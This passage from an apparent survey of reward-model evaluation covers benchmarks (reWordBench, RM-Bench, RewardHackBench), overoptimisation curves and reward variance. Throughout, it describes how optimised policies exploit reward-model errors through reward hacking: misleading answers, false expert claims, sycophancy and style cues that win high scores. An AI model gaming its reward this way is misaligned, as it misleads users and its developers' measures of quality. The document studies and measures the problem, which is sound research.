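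Two other differences between the designs do not explain the gap either. An implicit reward uses the hidden state at every token, while an explicit reward uses only the last. An implicit reward also subtracts the reference model's log-probability. The team trained explicit models on the average of all the hidden states, and implicit models without the reference, and the pattern stayed the same. They ran these checks only on Llama 3.1 8B. The reference can still matter when scoring, since leaving it out at that stage lowered the accuracy of DPO-trained models on *RM-Bench* by 6 to 14 points.

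*Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) describes another problem with implicit models that reward each token separately. They have to divide one final outcome among many tokens, which makes the training signal noisy. This noise could add to the dependence on wording, and Razin and colleagues expect that other factors are involved.

### A trend for one kind may not fit the other

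A trend fitted to explicit models trained on RewardMATH would predict close to 99% accuracy on the RewardBench mathematics pairs for a model with about 97% held-out accuracy. An implicit model with the same held-out accuracy scored 51.5%, so its effective robustness relative to that trend would be about −47 points. On code, the same model's effective robustness would be about +14 points. Neither number measures how robust implicit models are in general, because the sign of effective robustness depends on the test.

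It is less certain that each kind has its own reliable trend. The held-out accuracies of the mathematics models are too close to 100% for a useful fit, and Lin and colleagues have only three models of each kind per training set. Their averages suggest that a single trend line for both kinds would be wrong by about 3 points for one kind or the other. That error is small compared with the mathematics result, but it is enough to reverse the choice between two good candidates.

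Public leaderboards often list both kinds together. In the original RewardBench results, an implicit model with 70 billion parameters and an explicit one with 7 billion scored 76.1 and 76.9 overall, but 52.8% and 74.3% on test sets from older preference data. On *RMGAP*, an implicit version of Tulu 3 8B had a pairwise accuracy of 55.4%, nearly 15 points below the best explicit model. These models also differ in their training data and base models, so the gaps can't be attributed to the kind of reward alone. A trend fitted to such a leaderboard would combine the effects of all these differences, which held-out accuracy doesn't measure.

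## Reward models tested on reworded and misleading answers

A benchmark can contain accidental cues to which answer is better. In the mathematics part of RewardBench, every correct solution puts its final answer in a LaTeX box and every wrong one puts it under an "# Answer" heading, so a reward model could score well just by favouring the box. Researchers have tested whether reward models rely on such cues by changing answers in ways that should not change their ranking, and by using pairs in which a familiar cue points to the worse answer.

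### Rewording a standard benchmark

In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) applied 28 changes to RewardBench pairs. Some follow fixed templates, such as adding spaces around punctuation. Others imitate everyday noise, such as typing errors, paraphrases and speech-recognition mistakes. The rest are each specific to one domain, such as swapping the two answer formats in mathematics or adding misleading comments to code. The team tested seven explicit reward models and three AI judges. The table gives the percentage accuracy of four of the reward models and one judge before and after five of the changes.

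| Change | Skywork 8B | URM 8B | InternLM2 20B | Skywork 27B | Skywork judge 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spaces around punctuation | 92 → 91 | 88 → 86 | 89 → 89 | 85 → 82 | 93 → 92 |
| Typing errors | 91 → 87 | 85 → 84 | 88 → 82 | 83 → 66 | 92 → 90 |
| Paraphrase | 91 → 75 | 85 → 73 | 88 → 80 | 83 → 68 | 92 → 82 |
| Swapped mathematics formats | 95 → 73 | 98 → 91 | 94 → 95 | 91 → 71 | 97 → 83 |
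| Misleading code comments | 93 → 22 | 86 → 15 | 96 → 56 | 80 → 39 | 99 → 42 |

Paraphrasing therefore lowers the accuracy of explicit reward models as well as the implicit ones that Razin and colleagues studied. The results for code show that the models relied on what the comments said, because the Skywork 8B model stayed at 93% when the same negative comment was added to both answers.

The reward model with the highest original accuracy lost first place after 18 of the 28 changes. This is weaker evidence than it seems because three of the seven reward models had tied at 92% on the full set of pairs. The mathematics result is stronger evidence, since Skywork 8B started one point ahead of InternLM2 and finished 22 points behind. The Skywork 27B figures may be unreliable because Wu and colleagues report a starting accuracy of 79% on all pairs, while Liu, Zeng and colleagues report 94.3% on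 RewardBench. The two teams average the results differently, but that is unlikely to explain the 15-point gap.

A language model wrote the paraphrases, and Wu and colleagues checked only a small number by hand. Some paraphrases may have changed which answer was better, which would explain part of the drop. By contrast, *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) paraphrased every answer in its benchmark, and the accuracy of six reward models changed by at most 2.1 points. It left the prompts unchanged, while Wu and colleagues reworded them too. How much paraphrasing affects accuracy therefore seems to depend on the test pairs and the rewriting method.

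*Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) examined reward models that use images to judge whether recorded behaviour carried out an instruction. Some were accurate on average but changed their verdict when the instruction was reworded. In one test, two general-purpose models switched between "success" and "failure" on more than half of the recordings. Dedicated reward models with 4 and 8 billion parameters were much more stable, so size alone does not make a model stable.

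### Training a reward model to ignore wording

Wu and colleagues tried to reduce this sensitivity during training. They used a dataset in which each answer $y$ has a recorded score $s$, and had a language model write a paraphrase $\tilde y$ of each answer. Training minimises the average of

$$\big(r(x,y)-s\big)^2+\alpha\,\big(r(x,y)-r(x,\tilde y)\big)^2.$$

The second term penalises the model for scoring an answer and its paraphrase differently. Suppose the model gives a reward of 3.2 to an answer whose recorded score is 3. This adds 0.04 to the loss. If the paraphrase gets 2.7, the second term adds another 2.5 with $\alpha = 10$, the value used in the main experiments.

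| RewardBench category | Original, standard training | Original, regularised | Changed, standard training | Changed, regularised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 90.5% | 78.3% | 82.6% |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% | 66.4% | 54.1% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 78.9% | 75.3% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 84.9% | 65.9% | 69.1% |

The regularisation penalty made the drop in accuracy smaller in all four categories. In Safety, the drop was smaller only because the regularised model started from lower accuracy on the original benchmark. Its accuracy on the changed pairs also fell, so relative robustness was negative. In the other three categories, the regularised model was worse on the original benchmark and better on the changed one, so a developer who picked the model with the higher RewardBench score would have chosen the more fragile one each time.

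The benefit extended beyond paraphrases. On Chat Hard, the average drop from the other changes fell from 17.1 to 8.9 points, while the drop from paraphrasing barely changed (6.6 to 6.4). Simply adding the paraphrases as extra training examples helped less.

### Substance against style

*RM-Bench* has 1,327 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. In most pairs the same language model, GPT-4o, wrote both answers, so a reward model gains little by recognising the writer. Each answer comes in three styles: short, detailed plain text, and detailed text with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. Pairing every version of the better answer with every version of the worse one gives nine comparisons per prompt, in three groups:

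- In Easy comparisons, the better answer has the more elaborate style.
- In Normal comparisons, both answers have the same style.
- In Hard comparisons, the worse answer has the more elaborate style.

A reward model that ignored style would score about the same on all three difficulty levels. The top model in the original results, an earlier Skywork 8B, scored 89.0% on Easy, 74.7% on Normal and 46.6% on Hard. On Hard comparisons, it scored 28.4% in mathematics and 30.7% in code, so it usually preferred the more elaborate wrong answer.

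Among the twenty models with the best overall scores, Easy and Hard accuracy have a correlation of −0.82, or −0.68 without one outlier, SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct. That model scored 57.5% on Easy and 69.4% on Hard, so it seems to favour plainer answers. Choosing models by their overall average exaggerates the negative correlation, because a model with a low Easy score needs a high Hard score to be included. Still, a model's reliance on style raises one score and lowers the other, as reliance on colour did in the two-feature example.

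Reward models could learn to rely on length from their training data. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites findings by Singhal and colleagues that annotators chose the longer answer in 56% to 63% of pairs across open preference datasets. Although this imbalance was mild, reward models trained on such data showed a strong correlation between length and reward.

Newer benchmarks also contain surface cues. *UNMASK* (2026) describes an automatic search for them in RewardBench 2. In the Focus part, length and formatting often distinguished the rejected answers. In the Safety part, apologetic refusals were an almost perfect cue. The search found no significant cues in the part about following precise instructions, though it might have missed some. These findings concern the test pairs, so they don't show that any particular reward model uses the cues.

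### New prompts and new sources of answers

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, trained reward models on 51,200 UltraFeedback prompts with answers by 17 language models. They then tested the reward models on other prompts, answers by four other language models, or both. A separate reward model, ArmoRM, labelled the better answer in both the training and test data, so the labelling rule stayed the same.

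Hong and colleagues report accuracy for the familiar case and Kendall's $\tau$ for the other three. Kendall's $\tau$ is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Without ties, pairwise accuracy is $(1+\tau)/2$, so a $\tau$ of 0.705 is an accuracy of 85.3%. The table converts $\tau$ to accuracy this way and shows per cent accuracy first with standard training, then with the penalty described below.

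| Base model | Familiar prompts and sources | New prompts | New answer sources | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 81.3 → 81.3 | 80.8 → 81.0 | 75.6 → 76.2 | 75.3 → 76.0 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 84.2 → 84.2 | 84.2 → 84.2 | 78.0 → 78.1 | 77.8 → 77.9 |
| Llama 3B | 84.8 → 84.9 | 84.0 → 85.1 | 81.0 → 82.0 | 80.5 → 81.5 |
| Qwen 3B | 85.0 → 85.4 | 85.3 → 86.0 | 79.6 → 80.0 | 79.4 → 80.5 |

The standard models lost less than a point of accuracy on new prompts but 4 to 6 points on answers from new language models. LeVine and colleagues found the same pattern with translated text. Some of the larger loss may come from harder pairs, because the 17 original language models ranged from weak early systems to GPT-4, while the four new ones were probably closer in quality.

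Hong and colleagues trace the loss to the hidden states. An explicit reward is the product of the length of the final layer's weights $u$, the length of the hidden state $h$ and the cosine of the angle $\psi$ between them:

$$r(x,y)=\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert h_{x,y}\rVert\cos\psi$$

Training rewards large gaps between good and bad answers. The length of $u$ stayed close to 1, so the gaps had to come from changes in the hidden states. The team found that the lengths of the hidden states spread out during training, and that their range on new data differed from their range on training data. They therefore added a penalty to the Bradley–Terry loss. For a batch $B$ of training pairs, the new loss is

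$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}}+\lambda\left(\frac{1}{2|B|}\sum_{i\in B}\big(r(x_i,y_i^+)+r(x_i,y_i^-)\big)\right)^2.$$

The term in brackets is the average reward in the batch. If the rewards are 5 and 3 for one pair and 4 and 2 for another, the average is 3.5 and the penalty is $12.25\lambda$. Subtracting 3.5 from every reward removes the penalty without changing the Bradley–Terry loss.

The hidden states were less spread out with the penalty, but the formula doesn't fully explain why. Rewards of 100 and −100 average to zero and incur no penalty. The formula's derivative is proportional to the batch average and is the same for every answer, which contradicts Hong and colleagues' claim that the penalty pushes back against each extreme reward in proportion to its size. A loss designed to widen the gaps further did worse than standard training in all four scenarios, which fits their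 account of the cause. The gains from the penalty itself were at most 1.2 points.

### Misleading answers in professional fields

*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) introduces RewardHackBench, which contains 1,203 pairs of a good answer and a misleading one. The misleading answers include ones that make unsupported claims of authority, use faulty reasoning, agree too much with the user, answer a different question, or hide errors behind polished writing. Lawyers and law students helped produce 784 new pairs about law, policy and compliance. In these pairs, the good and misleading answers have almost the same average length, so simply preferring the longer answer does little to identify the good one.

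The other 419 of the 967 test pairs (43%) come from the Chat Hard part of RewardBench, so the same eight reward models can be compared on standard and new pairs. The third and fourth columns combine the published category results, and all figures are accuracies in per cent.

| Reward model | All test pairs | RewardBench pairs | New professional pairs | *RM-Bench* Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3 0.6B | 67.5 | 63.0 | 71.0 | 56.9 |
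| InternLM2 1.8B | 70.0 | 65.2 | 73.7 | 59.6 |
| GRM-Llama-3.2 3B | 74.2 | 85.0 | 66.1 | 53.0 |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.2 3B | 82.8 | 83.3 | 82.5 | **69.4** |
| RM-Mistral 7B | 71.0 | 58.5 | 80.7 | 44.4 |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1 8B | **84.1** | **88.8** | 80.5 | 54.7 |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 8B | 71.8 | 63.7 | 77.9 | 50.5 |
| InternLM2 20B | 79.9 | 76.4 | **82.7** | 62.7 |

A different model comes first on each of the three kinds of test. GRM-Llama-3.2 falls from second on the RewardBench pairs to last on the new ones, while RM-Mistral rises from last to third. Across the eight models, the correlation between accuracy on these two sets is only 0.05. Eight models are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, but in this sample the RewardBench pairs predicted the ranking on the new ones poorly.

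As with the image datasets, averages hide failures on particular groups. GRM-Llama-3.2 was right on 74.2% of all pairs but only 21.4% (15 of 70) of those where the misleading answer lacked appropriate caveats. Guessing would be expected to get about 35 of those 70 right, far more than the model did.

The 20-billion-parameter InternLM2 model has a lower overall average than two Skywork models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. In the table by Liu, Bo and colleagues, it is ahead of each Skywork model on six subcategories, behind on five and level on two, although they write that it does worse on most. It falls behind mainly on the RewardBench pairs about answers to a different question. On the new pairs, it is level with the 3B model.

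RewardBench scores predicted *RM-Bench* scores well among models that differed in size and base model but shared training data, and poorly among models from different developers. Liu, Zeng and colleagues publish scores for six Skywork-V2 models, all trained on the same curated data, and the correlation between the two benchmarks is 0.95. Among eight older reward models from various developers, the correlation is 0.07. One of those older *RM-Bench* scores is about 5 points lower than the score Hong and colleagues report for the same model, but using the higher figure raises the correlation only to 0.17.

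### Interventions that raise one score or both

Liu, Bo and colleagues also propose HARVE, which edits the final layer of a finished reward model. For each of the three or four professional categories where the model is weakest, they take training pairs on which it preferred the misleading answer. The average difference between the two answers' hidden states gives a direction associated with the mistake. They then reduce the weight that the final layer gives to these directions:

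$$u_{\text{new}}=u-\alpha P u$$

Here $P$ projects $u$ onto the space spanned by the directions. Setting $\alpha$ to 1 removes that part of $u$, and the team used values from 1.1 to 2.5, which reverse its sign.

Accuracy on the targeted categories rose by an average of 21.1 points. Accuracy on the other categories rose for five models and fell for three, though the paper's text says it rose for all eight. *RM-Bench* Hard accuracy rose for seven models, but RM-Mistral accounts for almost half the total gain, and the team consulted *RM-Bench* when choosing $\alpha$. On the RewardBench pairs, HARVE helped the weaker models most and lowered the accuracy of three of the four strongest.

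Wang and colleagues instead changed the weight of each training pair. They made many small random changes to a trained model's parameters and recorded which training pairs had losses that rose and fell with the losses on *RM-Bench*. From this they estimated how giving a pair more weight would affect the Easy, Normal and Hard scores. They then chose weights to raise the Hard score and accept a lower Easy score, and retrained the model. A second version used fifteen targets, one for each combination of difficulty and subject. Since they chose the weights using *RM-Bench*, RewardBench 2 is the fairer test of side effects.

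In *RM-Distiller*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared ways of training a small reward model with help from a larger language model. Some runs used existing preference pairs, and others used newly generated answers labelled by the larger model. The table gives these and the other results as percentage-point changes from each study's own baseline.

| Intervention | Standard benchmark | Reworded or misleading test |
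|---|---|---|
| *RM-Distiller*, generated answers | +9.2 (RewardBench) | +18.6 (*RM-Bench* Hard) |
| Minimum score gaps, existing pairs | +4.8 (RewardBench) | +5.0 (*RM-Bench* Hard) |
| HARVE, average of eight models | +2.6 (RewardBench pairs) | +5.3 (*RM-Bench* Hard) |
| *RM-Distiller*, existing pairs | +9.8 (RewardBench) | −1.2 (*RM-Bench* Hard) |
| Written critiques added to answers, existing pairs | +8.4 (RewardBench) | −2.9 (*RM-Bench* Hard) |
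| Paraphrase penalty, average of four categories | −3.7 (RewardBench) | +2.2 (reWordBench) |
| Reweighting, three targets | −1.4 (RewardBench 2) | +14.2 (*RM-Bench* Hard) |
| Reweighting, fifteen targets | −4.3 (RewardBench 2) | +10.2 (*RM-Bench* Hard) |

The first three raise both scores. *RM-Distiller*, which combines minimally edited answers, graded scores and a penalty for losing the ability to write, raises both only with generated answers. The baseline trained on those answers scored just 13.6% on Hard, which left a lot of room for improvement. The baseline trained on existing pairs scored about 30 points higher on Hard, at 43.2%, but only 3.5 points higher on RewardBench, so a developer looking at RewardBench alone would have seen little of the difference.

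Methods that raise Hard accuracy often lower Easy accuracy. On an 8B model, the strongest sum-to-zero penalty raised Hard accuracy from 47.8% to 55.7% but lowered Easy accuracy from 88.4% to 81.9%, and the overall score stayed at about 70%. *SteerRM* (2026) suppresses internal features linked to formatting, without retraining the model. Wang and colleagues report that it raised one model's Hard accuracy by 10.3 points and lowered its Easy accuracy by 5.5 points.

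Whether such an exchange is worthwhile depends on how often style favours the better answer in the new data. This rough calculation weights Wang and colleagues' Easy and Hard accuracies accordingly and leaves out pairs in which both answers have the same style.

| Pairs where style favours the better answer | Original model | Three targets | Fifteen targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 69.5% | 66.8% | 70.2% |
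| 40% | 60.5% | 63.4% | 64.4% |
| 10% | 46.9% | 58.3% | 55.5% |

The three-target version, which has the largest Hard gain, is the least accurate of the three models when style favours the better answer in 60% of pairs, and the most accurate when it does so in 10%. In open preference datasets, the preferred answer is the longer one in close to 60% of pairs. An ordinary held-out split would therefore favour the original model over the three-target version, even if style rarely favoured the better answer in later use.

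## Reward-model benchmark scores and the results of training on the reward

In the tests described so far, the answers came from annotators' datasets, other language models or paraphrasing tools, and the reward model did not influence them. When a developer uses the reward model to select answers or to train a policy, the process searches for answers with high scores, so the new data depend on the reward model's mistakes.

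### How best-of-N turns a rare mistake into a common one

In this invented example, half of a policy's answers are good, 49% are poor, and 1% are just as poor but contain a trick, such as a false claim that an expert has checked them. The reward model gives a good answer 2 points, a poor one 1 point and a trick answer 3 points. If someone tests it on random pairs of one good and one bad answer, only 2% of the pairs contain the trick, so its pairwise accuracy is 98%. Best-of-N then gives these results:

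| N | Average reward of the chosen answer | Chosen answer is good | Chosen answer has the trick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.52 | 50% | 1% |
| 4 | 1.98 | 90% | 4% |
| 16 | 2.15 | 85% | 15% |
| 64 | 2.47 | 53% | 47% |
| 256 | 2.92 | 8% | 92% |

The reward rises all the way down the table, but the chance of a good answer peaks at about 93% with six samples and then falls, because a larger sample is more likely to include a trick answer, which always gets the highest reward. An AI judge that picks the best of several answers can fail in the same way. Reinforcement learning can make the problem worse than best-of-N does, because it can also train the policy to produce trick answers more often.

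By inference, the linear-trend theorem for image classifiers doesn't apply here, because it assumes a shift that is independent of the model's weights.

### Overoptimisation curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this rise and fall in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human ratings at every stage of optimisation would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgment. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on the gold model's labels, optimised policies against the proxies, and tracked the policies' gold-model scores.

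They measured how far a policy had moved by its KL divergence from the starting policy, which is zero when the two give every answer the same probability and grows as they diverge. With $d$ as the square root of this divergence, the following curves fitted the change in gold reward:

$$R_{\text{best-of-N}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha' - \beta' \log d)$$

The $\alpha$ terms describe the early gains, and the $\beta$ terms describe the losses from optimising too hard. The best-of-N curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and the reinforcement-learning curve at $d = e^{\alpha'/\beta' - 1}$. For best-of-N, the KL divergence is about $\log N - (N-1)/N$, so $d$ grows very slowly with the number of samples. If $\alpha$ were 1 and $\beta$ were 0.25, quality would peak at $d = 2$, or about 150 samples, and would return to its starting level at about 24 million samples.

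Later work found overoptimisation by using a program, rather than a gold reward model, to check answers. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) sampled 32 answers to each question from the same language model. On average across five benchmarks, reward models picked better answers from larger samples. On the coding benchmark MBPP-Plus, however, many picked worse answers as the sample grew. Several of the reward models were close to or below chance at telling the correct program from the incorrect one in a pair, so a sample of 32 was large enough to make their choices worse.

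Later work also showed that a reward model's accuracy doesn't determine the shape of its curve.

### Ten reward models that take turns as the gold standard

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models from Llama 3 8B, each with a different share of the training labels flipped. Each took a turn as the gold standard while the other nine served as proxies, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, the team optimised the same starting policy $\pi_0$ once against the gold model and once against the proxy. They then computed the share of the possible gain that the proxy had achieved:

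$$\frac{J(\pi_{\text{proxy}}) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi_{\text{gold}}) - J(\pi_0)}$$

Here $J$ is the average gold reward of a policy's answers. If $J$ starts at 2 and reaches 5 with the gold model but 4 with the proxy, the proxy achieves two thirds of the possible gain.

With the gold model's preferences as the correct labels, the proxies' accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation with this share of 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a common reinforcement-learning method that limits how much each update can change the policy. These figures are less certain than 90 independent results would be, because the 90 pairs come from only ten reward models. Proxies with similar accuracy also led to policies of quite different quality. When Wen and colleagues ranked the PPO policies by gold reward, the one trained with the most accurate proxy had an average reciprocal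 rank of 0.52, close to the 0.50 of a policy that always came second.

The choice of test pairs changed the correlation. Pairs written by the policy's own language model lowered it to 0.64 for best-of-N and raised it only to 0.65 for PPO. The quality of the answers mattered more. For PPO, the most informative pairs combined a very good answer with a middling one, probably because PPO pushes the policy towards answers that the gold model ranks highly. For best-of-N, pairs of a middling answer and a poor one were more informative. Comparing five answers per prompt instead of two raised both correlations by 0.02 to 0.03.

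Accuracy in a subject did not always predict the gain in that subject either. Accuracy on mathematics pairs had a rank correlation of 0.61 with the gain on mathematics prompts for best-of-N, but only 0.15 for PPO, possibly because PPO trains on all subjects together, so training on one can affect results on another.

Wen and colleagues also worked out what to expect if a proxy's score were simply the gold score plus independent random noise, $r = r^* + z$. If both parts are normally distributed with variances $\sigma_r^2$ and $\sigma^2$, the average share of a high score that reflects real quality is

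$$s = \frac{\sigma_r^2}{\sigma_r^2 + \sigma^2}.$$

They computed the relation between $s$ and pairwise accuracy $a$ numerically, but it also has an exact form, $s = \sin^2\!\big(\pi(a - \tfrac12)\big)$. At 70% accuracy, about 35% of a score's excess over the average is real. That share rises to about 65% at 80% accuracy and about 90% at 90% accuracy.

In this model, harder optimisation always helps, because the gold reward of the selected answer keeps rising at a fraction $s$ of the rate of the proxy reward. Some of the best-of-N curves behaved that way. With a different gold model, though, the gold reward fell under nearly all the proxies, although they were about as accurate as in the first case. Rare answers that the proxy badly overrates can explain a fall, as in the example with the trick, but random noise of this kind can't. Such answers barely affect pairwise accuracy.

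### Human votes on nine trained policies

Frick and colleagues had people judge the trained policies, whereas Wen's experiment used another reward model. They took nine popular reward models with high RewardBench scores and used each to label 16 answers by Llama 3.1 8B to each of 8,000 prompts. They then used DPO to train a copy of Llama on each reward model's labels. Visitors to LMArena (then called Chatbot Arena) cast 12,190 votes in blind comparisons among the nine trained copies and three unaltered models.

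The untrained model had an Arena score of 1178, with a margin of error of about 10 points. Four of the nine reward models produced clearly better policies, which scored from 1200 to 1216. Another four produced policies that scored from 1172 to 1176, so training on their labels made no difference that voters could detect. The policy trained with the 7-billion-parameter InternLM2 reward model scored 1204, and the one trained with the 20-billion-parameter version scored 1173, although the larger reward model was slightly more accurate at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

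Frick and colleagues compared these scores with many measures of the reward models. The best predictor was pairwise accuracy on 16,038 earlier human votes, with a reported overall correlation of 0.77. Measures of how well a reward model ranked 20 language models had almost no correlation with the results. A reward model that is often wrong about individual answers can still rank language models well, because the ranking averages over thousands of answers, but DPO learns from individual pairs. RewardBench scores had a negative correlation with the results, though the reward models were chosen for their high RewardBench scores, which left a narrow range to compare.

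A reward model's accuracy in its weakest categories predicted the results of training slightly better than its average accuracy did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. Frick and colleagues suggest that a policy can exploit any subject where the reward model is weak.

With nine independent models, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2 to 0.95. The true value is probably lower than 0.77, because the team compared many measures on the same nine policies, and the highest of many correlations tends to be an overestimate. DPO trained on a fixed set of answers, so training could not find new answers that the reward model overrated. The result is therefore fairly good evidence that accuracy matters for choosing training pairs, but it provides little evidence about reinforcement learning.

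### RewardBench 2 predicts best-of-N better than PPO

Malik and colleagues tested RewardBench 2 against both uses of a reward model. For best-of-N, they took questions from seven existing tests and generated 16 answers to each with Tulu 3 8B SFT, a language model that had not yet had preference training. They then had 113 reward models choose among the answers. The reward models' RewardBench 2 scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the answers they chose.

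This sample is the largest in any of these studies, and the benchmark prompts did not overlap with the tests. The correlation is high partly because the reward models ranged from poor to excellent. Many also came from the team's own training runs, which varied the base model, the data and the training settings. The benchmark's factuality questions were the best predictor overall, and its mathematics questions predicted results in mathematics and code especially well. Results on IFEval, which tests how well models follow precise instructions, were harder to predict.

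For PPO, the team trained the same language model with each of 17 reward models and averaged its results over nine tests. The model averaged 54.1 before this training, and a version trained by DPO on the same preference data averaged 60.3. Reward models with very low RewardBench 2 scores led to worse policies, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 all led to policies about as good as the DPO version. RewardBench 2 scores could therefore be used to rule out the worst reward models for this policy, but not to choose among the rest.

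The levelling off may look tidier than it would in practice, because Malik and colleagues report the best version of the policy saved during each run, across a variety of training settings. If a policy improved and then declined from overoptimisation, its result would not show the decline. A developer would need other tests to know when to stop training.

PPO gave much worse results when the reward model was built from a different starting model than the policy, or trained on different prompts from those used in PPO. The difference in starting model did more damage. Reward models built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct often failed to improve the Tulu 3 8B SFT policy, even when their benchmark scores were among the highest and although both starting models descend from the same base model. Changing the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting policy did not remove this problem.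 Other reward-model benchmarks also predicted best-of-N results well and PPO results poorly.

Malik and colleagues advise developers doing reinforcement learning to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own language model, instead of downloading the reward model itself. A benchmark score describes only the reward model, but that model's usefulness in PPO also depends on the policy.

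### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so it always picks the best answer if the reward model ranks every answer correctly. Reinforcement learning also uses the size of the differences between scores. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that small differences can make training very slow, however accurate the ranking is.

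The relevant quantity is reward variance, which measures how widely the scores of a policy's answers to the same prompt are spread:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]$$

In this invented example, a policy writes each of three answers a third of the time.

| | True quality | Reward model A | Reward model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.9 |
| Answer 2 | 0 | 0.00 | −0.6 |
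| Answer 3 | −1 | −0.02 | −0.3 |
| **Pairwise accuracy** | | **100%** | **67%** |
| **Reward variance** | | **0.0003** | **0.42** |

A policy-gradient method makes an answer more likely in proportion to how far its reward is above the policy's average. For a simple policy with one adjustable number per answer, the first steps of training would raise true quality 30 times as fast with B as with A, even though B ranks answers 2 and 3 in the wrong order. Both reward models would eventually lead the policy to answer 1, but a developer with a limited budget might stop training with A long before the policy got there.

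Multiplying all of A's scores by 45 would solve the problem here. The problem is harder to fix if a reward model gives very low scores to nonsense that the policy never writes and nearly equal scores to everything it does write. The scores then cover a wide range, but little of that range helps train the policy. The same reward model can therefore have high variance for one policy and low variance for another.

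Theorem 1 in the paper shows that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to $V^{-1/3}$, where $V$ is the average reward variance at the start of training. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes the minimum time ten times as long. This limit applies to true quality as well as to the reward model's own score. The theorem covers the usual kind of language model but assumes exact gradients and very small training steps, while real training estimates the gradients from samples.

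To test the theory, Razin and colleagues treated an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward and used it to label all the data. They trained five reward models on UltraFeedback prompts, each with a different share of the prompts having UltraFeedback's answers replaced by the policy's own. They made a sixth by moving the true reward's scores closer together without changing their order. The table gives each model's accuracy on two kinds of answers to prompts not used to train the reward models, and the variance of its scores after the team put all the models' scores on a common scale.

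| Training prompts with the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 63.0% | 66.0% | 0.630 |
| 75% | 73.2% | 65.6% | 0.616 |
| 50% | 75.8% | 64.0% | 0.555 |
| 25% | 75.4% | 61.6% | 0.438 |
| None | 76.2% | 58.7% | 0.314 |
| Squeezed true reward | 100% | 100% | 0.111 |

The reward model trained only on UltraFeedback answers had the best held-out accuracy of the five, 76.2%, but was right on only 58.7% of pairs written by the policy. This 17.5-point drop appeared before reinforcement learning had changed the policy. Some of it probably comes from harder pairs, since even the model trained entirely on the policy's answers reached only 66%. But the UltraFeedback-trained model also fell from first of the five to last on the policy's answers, which it would have to score in training.

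Reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the improvement in true reward after one pass of reinforcement learning over the prompts. The correlation was −0.51 for accuracy on UltraFeedback answers and −0.28 for accuracy on the policy's answers. It was highest, at 0.94, for an average of variance and accuracy. These figures cover the six reward models in the table, as the published rank correlations show.

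The negative correlations come largely from the squeezed reward model, which is perfectly accurate but was built so that the policy would learn slowly from it. Variance and accuracy on the policy's answers rank the other five reward models in the same order, so we can't tell from those five which of the two mattered. Perfect accuracy is still not enough for fast learning, because the policy improved much more slowly with the squeezed model than with less accurate reward models.

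In the first passes, training on one of the imperfect reward models improved the policy faster than training on the unsqueezed true reward, which had a variance of 0.256. With longer training, the true reward of policies trained on imperfect models levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. High variance speeds up learning, but it also makes the policy learn the reward model's errors faster. In a further test of four public reward models, the one with the highest variance for every policy produced the largest rise in its own score but not the largest rise in true reward. The reward model that worked best depended on the policy.

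These results suggest one reason why RewardBench 2 scores predicted best-of-N performance better than they predicted PPO performance. Low reward variance might also explain part of the drop in performance when the reward model and the policy started from different models.

### Checking the reasons for a verdict

Some newer reward models write out their reasons before choosing between two answers, much as AI judges do. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two of these, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, whose accuracies differed by less than a point on each of three benchmarks. Each was used to train a copy of the same policy, Qwen3-8B. Both policies earned steadily higher rewards, but on separate tests of reasoning, code and conversation, the one trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving while the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse.

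The team then checked whether the reward models had chosen the right answer for the right reason. In the paper's example, a user describes a presentation that went badly, and the better answer is the more sympathetic one, but a reward model might choose it only because it has bullet points. Google's large language model Gemini 3 Pro wrote reference reasons for each pair and judged whether a reward model's reasons matched them. On HelpSteer3, 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts had reasons that didn't match, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B.

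Lai and colleagues define the fidelity score as the share of pairs with both a correct verdict and matching reasons. On HelpSteer3, its correlation with the quality of the trained policies was 0.947, compared with 0.366 for ordinary accuracy. Judging by the published scores, the correlations appear to cover seven reward models: RRM-32B and three versions of Qwen3 at each of two sizes. RRM-32B did so badly that it strongly influences the result. The columns that exclude it are rough calculations from the published scores, not figures from the paper.

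| Benchmark | Accuracy, all seven | Accuracy, without RRM-32B | Fidelity, all seven | Fidelity, without RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.37 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
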